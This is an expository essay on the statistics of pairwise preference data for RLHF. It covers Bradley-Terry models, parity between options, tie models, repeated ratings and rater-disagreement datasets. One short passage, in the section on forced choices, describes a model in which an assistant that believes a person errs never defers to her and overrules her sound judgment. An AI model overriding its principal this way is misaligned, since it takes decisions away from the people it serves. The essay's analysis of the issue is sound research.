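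Goodman illustrates the resulting errors with Alice, who chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet. The usual model of rational choice infers that she finds the pie at least as tasty. If she also likes pie better with whipped cream, the model predicts that she will tend to choose pie with cream over sorbet. If pie and sorbet are on a par for her, neither inference is reliable. Limiting the model to easier choices would require recognizing the hard ones in advance, and he sees no obvious way to do that.

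Goodman's argument works well against the claim that a single number can represent every relation of value. His further conclusions, that humans "do not have anything like a reward function" and that AI cannot resolve hard choices, need more support. A single number can still be a safe guide to action. The scores at a weight of 0.5, for example, never put a worse letter above a better one, and a machine that used them to choose among A, B and C would write a good letter. The scores would mislead only someone who took A+'s 0.05 lead over B to mean that A+ is better. Goodman could reply, following Chang, that hard choices call for a commitment, which a score cannot provide, but this matters less for letters than for careers.

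### Where the objection comes from

Economists and psychologists found these problems long before anyone trained a language model. In 1959, Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices from a set of any size. As *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) describes it, each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing it is that value divided by the total value of the options on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, where the reward is the logarithm of Luce's value.

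Luce's rule implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu criticized it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Gul and colleagues give a modified version of his example, in which a traveler takes a train half the time when the only alternative is a yellow bus, and just as often when it is a red bus. Since she does not care about color, she is also equally likely to take either bus when those are the only options. Luce's rule then gives each of the three a probability of one third when all are available. But adding a bus that differs only in color gives her no reason to take the train less often, so one would expect her to keep taking it about half the time and to divide the rest between the buses.

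Debreu's objection is about choices among three or more options. The traveler is equally likely to choose either option in each pair, and the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices perfectly. The objection still matters for language models, which select from an enormous number of possible answers, many nearly identical. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" as an example. Adding "feline" should not make a person less likely to choose "dog", but it does in the models that the usual methods of learning from human feedback rely on. The paper argues that these methods can reward undesirable messages as a result.

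The example of the improved letter is a separate objection that applies directly to pairs. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces it to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958, a year before Luce's book. He imagined a consumer who is equally likely to choose either of two bundles of goods because they involve many difficult trade-offs. A small addition to the first bundle makes it clearly better than before, but it should not settle the choice between the two. In 1965, Luce and Patrick Suppes credited Leonard Savage with a version about a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. She is just as undecided between the pony and a second bicycle with a bell, though she immediately picks that bicycle over the plain one. Amos Tversky introduced the version with a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome in 1972.

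All of these examples challenge a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this property, if people choose one option over a second at least half the time, and the second over a third at least half the time, they choose the first over the third at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model guarantees this because the reward gap between the first and third options is the sum of the other two gaps. For the letters, this means that if A+ beats A 95% of the time and A ties with B, A+ must beat B at least 95% of the time.

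Real choices often violate the property. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer in which 21 Caltech students chose between simple lotteries. For each student, the experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then offered a third lottery that was plainly better than the low-risk one. Students chose it over the low-risk lottery 95% of the time, but over the high-risk one only 78% of the time. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these three results with equal numbers of comparisons, it predicts 88% and 85% instead. It also predicts that students would choose the high-risk lottery over the low-risk one 57% of the time, rather than about half the time.

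This pattern shows that some pairs are harder to compare than others, but it doesn't prove parity, because one option may still be better. Tversky and Russo found the pattern in 1969 when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Each pair contained the same rectangle and one of two slightly smaller ones, which had equal areas. The inmates identified the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but 67% of the time when the shapes were very different, although there was a correct answer in both cases. Female túngara frogs show a similar pattern when they choose between mating calls.

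A violation of Luce's rule can also make the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer B to A. If these are the only letters, B gets the higher reward. But suppose the data also include a slightly colder copy of A, which loses to A by 95 to 5 and to B by 55 to 45. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 140 in all and B wins 110. The fit now puts A ahead of B by 0.44 and predicts that 61% of raters prefer A, although 55% still prefer B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation. The trained system almost always chose the option the majority preferred when the data had only two options, but almost always chose the other one when the data included a third. In my example, as in the three-letter fit, the ranking depends only on total wins because each pair is compared equally often. Ranking by total wins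 is called the Borda count, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the general result.

### Errors that move together

The standard model can be repaired. Its error is to give each letter its own independent random term, when a rater's fondness for warmth raises both A and A+ in her estimation. That fondness largely cancels out when she compares the two, leaving the small difference in warmth, which nearly everyone judges the same way. It doesn't cancel out when she compares A+ with B, so differences in taste between raters far outweigh the improvement from A to A+.

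He and Natenzon study a family of models that allow for this. The probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j))

where u is the utility of each option, d is a distance that grows as the options become less alike, and F is an increasing function that turns the ratio into a probability. A small advantage can therefore be decisive between two similar letters and almost invisible between two different ones. One member of the family, the covariance probit model, lets the random terms follow a joint normal distribution, and d is then the standard deviation of their difference. The more closely two terms move together, the smaller d becomes.

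Another member, Daniel McFadden's nested logit model, sorts similar options into groups and uses a shorter distance within each group. Suppose A and A+ are in one group and B is in another, A and B have a utility of 0, and the distance between groups is 1. A utility of 0.12 for A+ then gives the more realistic 53/47 split between A+ and B, and a distance of about 0.04 between A and A+ gives the 95/5 split, so the model fits all three results exactly. It cannot fit a perfectly even split between A+ and B, because their utilities would have to be equal, but no real dataset could distinguish an even split from a very slight lead.

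Tversky's solution, elimination by aspects, also belongs to this family. In his model, a person picks a feature that some options have and discards the options without it. A trip to Paris with a bonus differs from the same trip without one only in the bonus, so the bonus determines the choice. When the choice is between Paris with the bonus and Rome, the bonus is one small feature among many and has little effect.

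These models predict choices much better, and they shrink the lead of A+ over B from 0.76 to 0.12. But they still give each letter one utility, and if the letters are on a par, reading that utility as quality is still a mistake, though a smaller one. The developer also needs some way to tell which answers are close variants of each other, which is easy with three letters but harder with a million answers.

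### How a reasonable rater comes to look careless

Forced choices can make even a single rater look unreliable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person with two utilities, such as one for warmth and one for clarity, and no fixed way of trading them off. She would rather say that she cannot compare the letters, but the form does not include that option. She therefore settles on a weight for the occasion, which varies randomly around a typical value, and picks the letter with the higher weighted score. When one letter is better on both qualities, she always chooses it.

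Benavoli and colleagues show that if her weights do not vary much, the probability that she chooses letter x over letter y is approximately

Φ(average gap / (τ × |warmth gap − clarity gap|))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the average gap is the difference between the letters at her typical weight, and τ measures how much her weight varies. This is another case of the formula He and Natenzon study, with the difference between the two gaps as the distance. With a typical weight of 0.5 and a τ of 0.1, she chooses A over C and A+ over A practically every time, A over B half the time, and A+ over B about 52% of the time.

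She has made no mistakes, but an observer who assumes she has a single utility would think she makes them, and makes more when the letters involve a trade-off. Benavoli and colleagues call the letters incomparable for her, but their definition requires only that each letter be ahead on one of her utilities, so it also includes letters that are on a par.

In one model, a machine assistant that wants to serve a person can act, do nothing or leave the decision to her. If she is fully rational, leaving it to her is never worse for the assistant than the alternatives. If the assistant believes that she makes errors and is certain of what she wants, it never leaves the decision to her. Such an assistant could therefore mistake her forced choices for errors and overrule her when her judgment was sound.

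Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start", which goes further than their proof. An assistant that is uncertain about a rater's utilities may still defer to her. The result also assumes that she chooses a new weight each time. A rater who has settled on a weight of 0.6 would choose A over B every time, so her answers would be consistent, and she would look mistaken only when compared with raters who have settled on 0.4.

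Methods that estimate each rater's reliability are meant to reduce the influence of careless raters when the correct answers are unknown. A typical method starts from the majority's answer to each question and scores raters by how often they agree with it. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to raters with high scores, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

Suppose that 100 raters each judge 20 pairs of letters. Ten pairs set a warm letter against a clear one that is on a par with it, and ten set a good letter against a poor one. Seventy raters favor warmth, 30 favor clarity, and all prefer the good letter to the poor one, but each rater picks the other option by mistake 5% of the time. The majority prefers the warm letter in the first ten pairs and the good letter in the rest. Raters who favor warmth agree with the majority 95% of the time. Those who favor clarity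 agree 5% of the time on the first ten pairs and 95% on the rest, which averages 50%, the same as a rater who flips a coin.

If a rater is right with probability p, the standard weight for her vote is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.94 for the raters who favor warmth and 0 for those who favor clarity. The method therefore gives no weight to 30 careful people, even for their sound judgments about the poor letters. On the first ten pairs, where the letters are on a par, the split goes from 68/32 to 95/5 and the reward gap grows from 0.75 to 2.94, the same as the gap between letters A and C.

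The damage depends on how many pairs involve a trade-off. If only two of the 20 pairs did, the raters who favor clarity would agree with the majority 86% of the time, and their votes would count for about three-fifths as much as the others'. A developer could estimate reliability only from pairs with a clear answer, but would first have to know which pairs those are.

### What the fitted rewards do measure

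Despite these problems, the fitted rewards have a precise meaning. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the choices themselves, without assuming that true scores generate them. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the population that supplies the data has some probability of favoring one over the other. Pukdee and colleagues ask how Bradley-Terry training relates to these probabilities.

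The training loss provably equals a constant plus a weighted average of the distance between the model's predictions and the population's probabilities. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of rewards reproduces all the probabilities, minimizing the loss over the whole population recovers those probabilities for the pairs that people compare. Otherwise, it finds the closest approximation the model allows.

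The standard model can be defended as a way to forecast the choices of similar raters. Whatever the reason for a 70/30 split, the reward gap correctly summarizes what the population chooses, and the forecast doesn't require knowing why raters differ.

The guarantee is limited when the model is wrong, because more data brings the learned rewards closer to the best approximation but cannot make that approximation accurate. Pukdee and colleagues tested the guarantee on artificial data with 16 items. They used two sets of choice probabilities with the same closest Bradley-Terry approximation, one that fitted the model and one that did not. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that fitted the model and 6.6 for the set that did not.

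Which approximation is closest also depends on what the developer chose to compare. In the three-letter example, where A+ beats A 95 to 5 and B splits evenly with each, changing the number of comparisons between A+ and A gives these results:

| Comparisons of A+ with A, relative to each other pair | Reward of A+ (B = 0) | Predicted: A+ over A | Predicted: A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 0.15 | 57% | 54% |
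| Equally many | 0.66 | 79% | 66% |
| Ten times as many | 1.24 | 92% | 78% |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. As the model gets better at predicting the real improvement, it gets worse at predicting the even split between A+ and B.

Pukdee and colleagues give a condition that helps anticipate such failures: choices fit the Bradley-Terry model if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are statistically independent. They warn that independence may fail badly when someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, which is how A+ came from A.

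A developer can therefore detect the problem with the three letters from the model's poor fit, but can't detect it in a single pair that splits 70/30, because the model fits that pair perfectly. The theorem is about the probability of choices. Drawing conclusions about the quality of the letters also requires assuming that all raters are trying to report the same value and that those who disagree have made errors. This assumption is reasonable for A and C but false for A and B if they are on a par. A developer can correctly read 0.85 as a forecast that 70 in 100 similar raters will choose A. It is a mistake to treat 0.85 as the amount by which A is better, and to train a language model to write warm letters on that basis.

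## How to tell a reasonable difference from a slip

If raters prefer letter A to letter B by 70 to 30, the developer needs to know whether the 30 who chose B slipped or care more about clarity. The usual data cannot show which, however many raters the developer hires, because each rater judges a pair once and has to pick a letter. The developer can collect better data fairly easily by asking some raters the same question twice, letting them decline to choose, or improving one of the letters and seeing who changes their choice.

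### What forced choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate exactly how much is missing. They assume each rater has a stable type, which covers anything lasting that affects her choices, from her values to how she reads the instructions. Her type determines how likely she is to prefer letter A, prefer letter B or have a neither-answer (a tie, an abstention or "cannot compare"). If she has a neither-answer but the form doesn't allow one, she chooses between A and B by flipping a fair coin.

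Call the probability that a rater chooses A minus the probability that she chooses B her lean. It runs from −1, for someone who always chooses B, to 1, for someone who always chooses A. Three numbers then describe the pair:

- μ is the average lean of all raters. A 70/30 split means that μ is 0.4.
- τ is the persistent disagreement, which is the variance of the lean from one rater to another. It is 0 if every rater has the same lean, and 1 if half of them always choose A and the other half always choose B.
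- α is the share of neither-answers that raters would give if the form allowed them.

Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same choices fit every combination of τ and α for which

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For an even split, this means that τ and α can each be anything from 0 to 1, as long as they add up to no more than 1. The three extreme cases are very different from each other:

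| What lies behind a 50/50 split | Two raters differ | One rater changes her answer | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater is noisy and leans neither way | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal camps with fixed preferences | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference, and the form makes them pick | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

A sensible developer would average out noise, might offer two camps different letters, and would not make raters without a preference name a winner. But any test that uses only anonymous forced choices to tell two of these cases apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, so in the worst case it is no better than flipping a coin.

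An uneven split can also be hard to interpret. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer A and the other 60 have no preference. The 60 divide about evenly, so A wins by about 70 to 30 even though nobody prefers B.

### Asking the same rater twice

The second and third columns of the table suggest a way forward. In all three cases two raters differ half the time, but only in the case of the two camps does each rater stick to her answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that this comparison measures persistent disagreement exactly:

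(chance that two raters differ) − (chance that one rater changes her answer) = τ / 2

To see why, suppose a choice of A scores 1 and a choice of B scores −1. The product of two answers is then 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is half of one minus the average product. The average product is m² for two answers from a rater with lean m, and μ² for answers from two different raters. The average of m² over raters, minus μ², is the variance of the lean, so the gap between the two chances is half that variance.

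Slips affect both the chance that a rater changes her answer when asked again and the chance that two raters differ, so they largely cancel out when the two are compared. Suppose every rater prefers A to the poor letter C but clicks on the wrong one 5% of the time. A rater asked twice changes her answer 9.5% of the time, and two raters differ equally often, so the gap is zero. Now suppose half the raters prefer A to B, half prefer B to A, and they slip just as often. Each rater still changes her answer 9.5% of the time, but two raters differ 50% of the time. This gap of 40.5 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in preferences.

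The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, given her type, but memory can make them dependent. If every rater is noisy but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it, only 25% change their answers. The gap is then 25 points, and the developer would infer a persistent disagreement of 0.5 where there is none. Leaving a few days between the two questions and mixing in other pairs should reduce the problem.

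A rater can also change her answer without making a slip. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that in many economics and psychology experiments, people chose differently when they faced the same risky choice again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable and complete preferences. A rater who thinks warmth and clarity matter about equally might favor warmth on Monday and clarity on Thursday, with good reasons on both days. If all raters were like her, repeats would show no persistent disagreement, and the formula would count a reasonable difference as noise.

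The opposite mistake, assuming that persistent disagreement is reasonable, is probably more tempting. Persistence rules out momentary inattention, but it doesn't show that both sides are reasonable, because biases persist too. A rater who always favors the longer letter, has misunderstood the instructions, or puts a weight of only 0.1 on warmth will choose the same way next week. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ can reflect different readings of the task as well as different values.

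A permissible preference has to survive full information by definition, which suggests a further check. If a rater overlooked the line about the reader still learning English, the developer can point it out and ask her again. Her choices on other pairs can also show that she gives a quality unreasonable weight, as the choice of a much colder, slightly clearer letter over B did.

### One choice among three letters

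One answer from each rater is also enough to detect camps, if she chooses among three letters instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, start with a population in which half of the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. They split 50/50 on any two letters, as they would if nobody cared about the difference.

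Suppose three letters differ only in tone, with one intimate, one neutral and one formal. Half of the raters prefer intimacy and give the letters rewards of 3, 0 and −3, respectively, while the other half prefer formality just as strongly. Votes between any two letters split evenly, but if each rater picks a favorite from all three, the neutral letter gets only about 5% of the votes. It would get a third if the raters did not care about tone.

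Chidambaram and colleagues take a general version of this result from econometrics. Choices among three or more options identify the full distribution of tastes if each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the options vary enough in those features, and the options a rater sees don't depend on her tastes. A technical condition also rules out distributions of taste with very heavy tails. The result assumes that, apart from taste, choices vary as the standard formula predicts. It therefore relies on an assumption about noise to identify the camps, whereas asking raters the same question again measures how much of the variation persists.

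Offering three options instead of two brought a modest gain in their simulation. They invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated rater make a single choice among phrases. They then trained several language models on the choices and measured how often the model best suited to each personality ranked phrases as that personality would. With two phrases to choose from, accuracy for the opposite personalities was 51.5% and 55.0%, where guessing gives 50%. With three, it rose to 58.4% for both but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Models trained on plentiful data labeled with the true personalities reached 71% to 77%.

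Many two-way choices by the same rater would also reveal her weights, but the number required grows with the number of features. Learning her weights on just warmth and clarity would not take many. A realistic reward model has thousands of features, and learning her weights on all of them would take far more choices than any rater could make.

### Letting raters choose neither

Adding a "neither" option to the form distinguishes noisy raters from raters who have no preference. Repeating questions cannot do this, because both groups change their answers half the time. Under the assumptions of Saravanan and colleagues, the share of raters who choose "neither" is α. But this option alone cannot distinguish noise from fixed camps, because no one in either group chooses it. A developer therefore needs both repeated questions and "neither" answers to determine all three numbers.

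Reasonable variation can add to either τ or α. Suppose again that any weight on warmth from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. A rater who has settled on 0.6 always chooses A, and one who has settled on 0.4 always chooses B, so they add to τ. A third rater thinks both weights are defensible, can't decide between them and answers "neither", which adds to α. All three respond sensibly to the same two letters, so a developer who looks only for camps of raters will miss the third.

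The most doubtful assumption is that raters with no preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin. They might instead click on the first letter, or on the longer one. Suppose nobody has a preference between A and B, but 70% choose A because it is longer. The forced choices then look exactly like a 70/30 preference for warmth. In general, the developer can learn only μ + cα from these choices, where c is the lean of the raters' forced picks. If the developer does not know c, even the average preference is uncertain.

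Showing the letters in random order means that a rater who habitually clicks on the first one will choose each letter about equally often, but it doesn't correct a habit of choosing the longer letter. Even in repeats, if half of the undecided raters always pick the longer letter and half always pick the shorter one, they will look like two camps with firm preferences. The developer also has to assume that raters use the "neither" option honestly, though a tired rater may click on it to get to the next pair.

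Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. Some pairs had mostly noise, some had persistent disagreement and some had many neither-answers, but all three groups had the same forced choices. With repeats alone, the method identified the pairs with persistent disagreement but couldn't tell the other two groups apart. With neither-answers alone, it identified the pairs with many neither-answers but couldn't separate noise from persistent disagreement. With both, it sorted all three groups reliably. This is good evidence that the mathematics works on samples of a realistic size, but no evidence that human raters satisfy the assumptions.

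Another obstacle is the amount of data the method needs. In the simulation, it had 512 forced choices for each pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers from a form that allowed "neither". Its mathematical guarantee, which is conservative, requires about 9,000 repeats to sort a single pair correctly with 95% confidence at the same separation between groups, while most answers are compared only once.

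The formula for repeats also holds on average over many pairs. A developer could measure the average gap to within about six percentage points by taking 500 pairs and having one rater judge each pair twice and another judge it once. This would show how much of the disagreement in the dataset persists, but not which pairs it comes from.

### What a tie means

Statisticians have had models for ties since the 1960s. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two best-known, both extensions of the Bradley-Terry model.

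Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. She names a winner only if the difference she perceives is above some threshold t, so

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − t))

with the same formula for B when the letters change places. Whatever probability remains goes to a tie.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from Luce's rule that the odds between two options depend only on their values. To preserve these odds, Davidson makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are then in proportion to

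e^r(A), e^r(B) and 2ν√(e^r(A) e^r(B))

where ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set both models so that two equal options tie half the time, which means a threshold of about 1.1 in the first and a ν of 1 in the second:

| Reward gap and model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, either model | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2.94, Rao-Kupper | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2.94, Davidson | 66% | 30% | 3% |

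In both models, a tie is a sign that two rewards are close. Chen and colleagues built each into DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers. Training then widens the gap between the two answers' implied rewards when one answer wins and narrows it when they tie.

Developers normally discard such pairs. Chen and colleagues mention that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 dropped pairs with similar answers before applying DPO. In their own experiments on translation and summarization, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse, which suggests why developers drop them. The two versions of DPO with a tie model could train on the same pairs without that loss, and the trained models stayed closer to the starting model.

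However, no human had called these pairs ties. For translation, Chen and colleagues generated 32 versions of each sentence, scored them with an automatic quality measure and took the two with the closest scores. For summaries, they took the pair with the smallest reward gap in a model they had already trained. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold similar to Rao and Kupper's and counts two answers as tied if GPT-4 gave them the same overall score. Its method predicted preferences better than DPO did. But two answers with the same score are equal by construction, so these experiments provide little evidence about human ties that have another cause.

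If raters call A and B a tie because the letters are on a par, pulling their rewards together does no harm until A+ is added. Then the earlier conflict returns, because ties with B pull all three rewards together while the preference for A+ over A pulls two of them apart. Rao and Kupper's threshold leaves some room for this, but it has the same problem as any fixed threshold once B+, a slightly clearer version of B, is added.

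Real ties often have more to do with the question. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, where users ask two anonymous models a question and pick the better answer or declare a draw. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. After a draw, the usual rating systems move the two models' ratings closer together, as in chess.

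Tang and colleagues tried not updating the models' ratings after a draw, which improved predictions of later votes, draws included, by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Skipping the updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes did not help. They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions as on the rest, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, though draws were slightly rarer among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

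These results show that a draw is poor evidence that two models are equally good, but they don't show that it is poor evidence that two answers are equally good. If both models correctly name the capital of France, the user can reasonably call it a draw, because the answers are equal in the respect that matters.

The most subjective questions were more likely to produce a winner. If parity usually led people to declare a draw, these questions should produce more draws, because they leave the most room for different weightings. Users may have definite preferences on matters of taste, as the raters in two camps do, so that reasonable differences on those questions mostly show up as opposite votes. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions. Either way, a developer who looked for parity only among the draws would probably find many easy factual questions and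 miss much of the disagreement about style.

### "Cannot compare" as a separate answer

A form would be more informative if it had separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare", like the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. An extension of the theorem by Saravanan and colleagues confirms that separate buttons are necessary, because if both answers share one, the developer learns how often people gave either answer but not how often they gave each.

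Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose learning from the "cannot compare" answers, which Christiano and colleagues dropped. Their model gives each option a separate reward for each quality, and a rater has four possible answers. She is likely to prefer either option if it is well ahead on every quality, to call the two equal if they match on every quality, and to say she cannot compare them if each is far ahead on a different quality.

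The model scores each answer a rater can give and turns the scores into probabilities. With two qualities, "prefer A" scores half the sum of A's leads over B, and "prefer B" scores the negative of that. "Equal" has a constant score, and the score for "cannot compare" rises with the spread of the leads. A leads B by 4 points in warmth and trails it by 4 in clarity, so the sum is zero and the spread is large. Suppose "equal" scores 1 and "cannot compare" scores half the difference between the two leads, divided by √2, which are plausible choices. The model then predicts that 78% of raters will say they cannot compare A and B. Replacing A with A+ raises this only to 79%. For A and C, the model predicts that 74% will prefer A and 15% will say they cannot compare them. Unlike a single reward, the model can therefore allow for an improvement to A that still leaves most raters unable to compare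 it with B.

This flexibility makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more qualities, no model that behaves in these natural ways can have a convex loss for every answer. A convex loss is like a bowl with a single lowest region, so training that keeps going downhill will reach it. Without convexity, training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The developer also has to choose the number of qualities in advance.

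A rater may answer "cannot compare" because the options' qualities really conflict, or because the request is unclear or information is missing. Drago and colleagues distinguish these cases, and their model covers only real conflicts. A rater who can't compare the letters may just lack information, such as whether the writer was a close friend of the family. If she finds out, she may choose easily.

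Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, raises a more basic objection to letting raters answer "incommensurable". Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal, which includes options on a par. Raters would have to reliably tell this apart from indifference and uncertainty, and Wang thinks few could do the careful conceptual work that requires. A developer could hire a small group of experts instead, but they would not represent the wider population.

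The objection seems right about labels. Philosophers took decades to distinguish equality, parity, incomparability and vagueness, and they still disagree about the distinctions. A rater with half a minute per pair will not apply these labels consistently. But a developer can ask her for ordinary comparisons and infer part of the answer from them.

### Improving one letter slightly

The small-improvement test, which Wang also describes, needs no special vocabulary. A rater who won't choose between A and B first compares A with A+, a slightly improved version of A, to check that she notices and likes the improvement. She then compares A+ with B. If she still won't choose, she was probably torn between warmth and clarity rather than indifferent.

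The small-improvement test works even with anonymous forced choices. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B and prefer A+ to A by 95 to 5. If everyone regards A and B as exactly equal, A+ should also beat B by about 95 to 5. In the earlier example, where the raters' weights varied, A+ beat B by only about 53 to 47. This is consistent with the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues, which assumes nothing about how choices on one pair relate to choices on another. The test adds the assumption that whatever beats one of two equal options also beats the other.

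When raters split close to 50/50, they may belong to groups with fixed, opposing preferences, or they may all be torn. Asking the same raters again can distinguish the two cases. Raters with fixed preferences will give the same answer, while torn raters who have to pick will often switch.

A developer can learn more from a series of improvements. Suppose A's warmth rises from 8 toward the maximum of 10 while its clarity stays at 4. A rater who puts a weight of w on warmth, where w is below one half, switches from B to A once A's warmth has risen by more than 4/w − 8 points. This threshold is about 0.9 points at a weight of 0.45, and 2 points, the most A's warmth can rise, at a weight of 0.4. The developer can therefore work out each rater's weight from the point at which she switches. A rater who still prefers B when A's warmth reaches 10 must have a weight below 0.4. If the permissible weights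 run from 0.4 to 0.6, she has a bad reason for consistently preferring B, which the developer would not have found by only repeating the original comparison. The developer still has to decide which weights are permissible, because the choices show only which weights people use.

The test can also give a false result. People may judge unlike options poorly, as with Tversky and Russo's rectangles, so when one of two exactly equal options is slightly improved, they might still not clearly prefer it. This could happen when raters find it hard to judge how a letter would affect a stranger.

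Economists have run related experiments on individuals, mostly with lotteries. Danan's *Dissertation Abstract* (2005) explains that a choice reveals a preference straightforwardly only if we assume that the person's preferences are complete, meaning that she always prefers one option or is indifferent. An experiment to test this assumption has to let people do something other than choose.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had subjects choose between a lottery and a sure amount of money, and let them postpone the choice to a later session for a small cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, because she would be equally happy with either option now. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that preferences were "significantly incomplete". This interpretation assumes that people pay to postpone because they are undecided, but they may also do so because they expect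 to learn something or to be in a different mood.

Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), took a different approach. Participants chose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or left the choice to chance. On standard assumptions, a person who prefers one bet should value a random choice between the two less than that bet, so she should leave the decision to chance only if she is indifferent. As the known odds improve step by step, she can be exactly indifferent at only one point. About half of the participants did not fit this pattern.

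The design is much like the small-improvement test, since each step makes one option slightly better. Cettolin and Riedl found that the behavior could not be explained by mistakes, a tendency to distort probabilities, or a failure to notice small differences. It fitted a model in which a person considers several estimates of the unknown odds and prefers one bet only if, roughly, it is better under all of them. This model resembles the unanimity ranking, with estimates of probability in place of weights on warmth and clarity.

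Complete preferences could still explain some of these choices, because a person may randomize to hedge against unknown odds. Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to separate hedging from incomplete preferences. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) give people an incentive to answer truthfully and identify choices that broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain. They attribute deliberate randomizing to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

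These experiments weaken Wang's objection, because the participants didn't have to know what an incomplete preference is to reveal one. We learn less from them about why someone cannot decide. In the studies of Cettolin and Riedl and of Halevy and colleagues, the difficulty came from uncertainty about the odds, and nobody had to weigh one kind of value against another. The participants were also choosing for themselves, while raters judge what would be good for someone else.

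Wang also claims that choices alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones or from cases of uncertainty. The claim about equality is too strong, because the small-improvement test can give good evidence against exact equality when raters notice the improvement and can judge the letters well. The claim about uncertainty is much harder to answer. A rater who is sure that one letter would comfort the widow more, but cannot tell which, will hesitate between A and B and still hesitate between A+ and B. Telling her more about the widow may resolve her doubt, and if it does, the letters were probably not on a par. If she has every relevant fact and still hesitates, Chang would say that neither letter is better, while an epistemicist would say that one is better but it is too hard to tell which. The rater would make the same choices in either case.

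## How much disagreement in real ratings is reasonable

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, but it is hard to say how much of this disagreement is reasonable. Some studies collect many ratings of each answer, others ask the same person twice, and one has raters review their own reasons. None does all three for preferences between answers, so any estimate has to combine partial evidence.

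### Contested pairs in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual ratings behind two datasets that had previously provided only one combined verdict per pair of answers. In MultiPref, four raters compare each of about 10,000 pairs, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie, and say whether their preference is slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters score each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counts a one-point difference between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

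One study counts a pair as contested if raters prefer different answers and at least one preference is significant. That describes 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or just over 30% of the two combined. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters have significant preferences on both sides. The original version of HelpSteer2 shows less disagreement because its makers left out the pairs raters disagreed on most.

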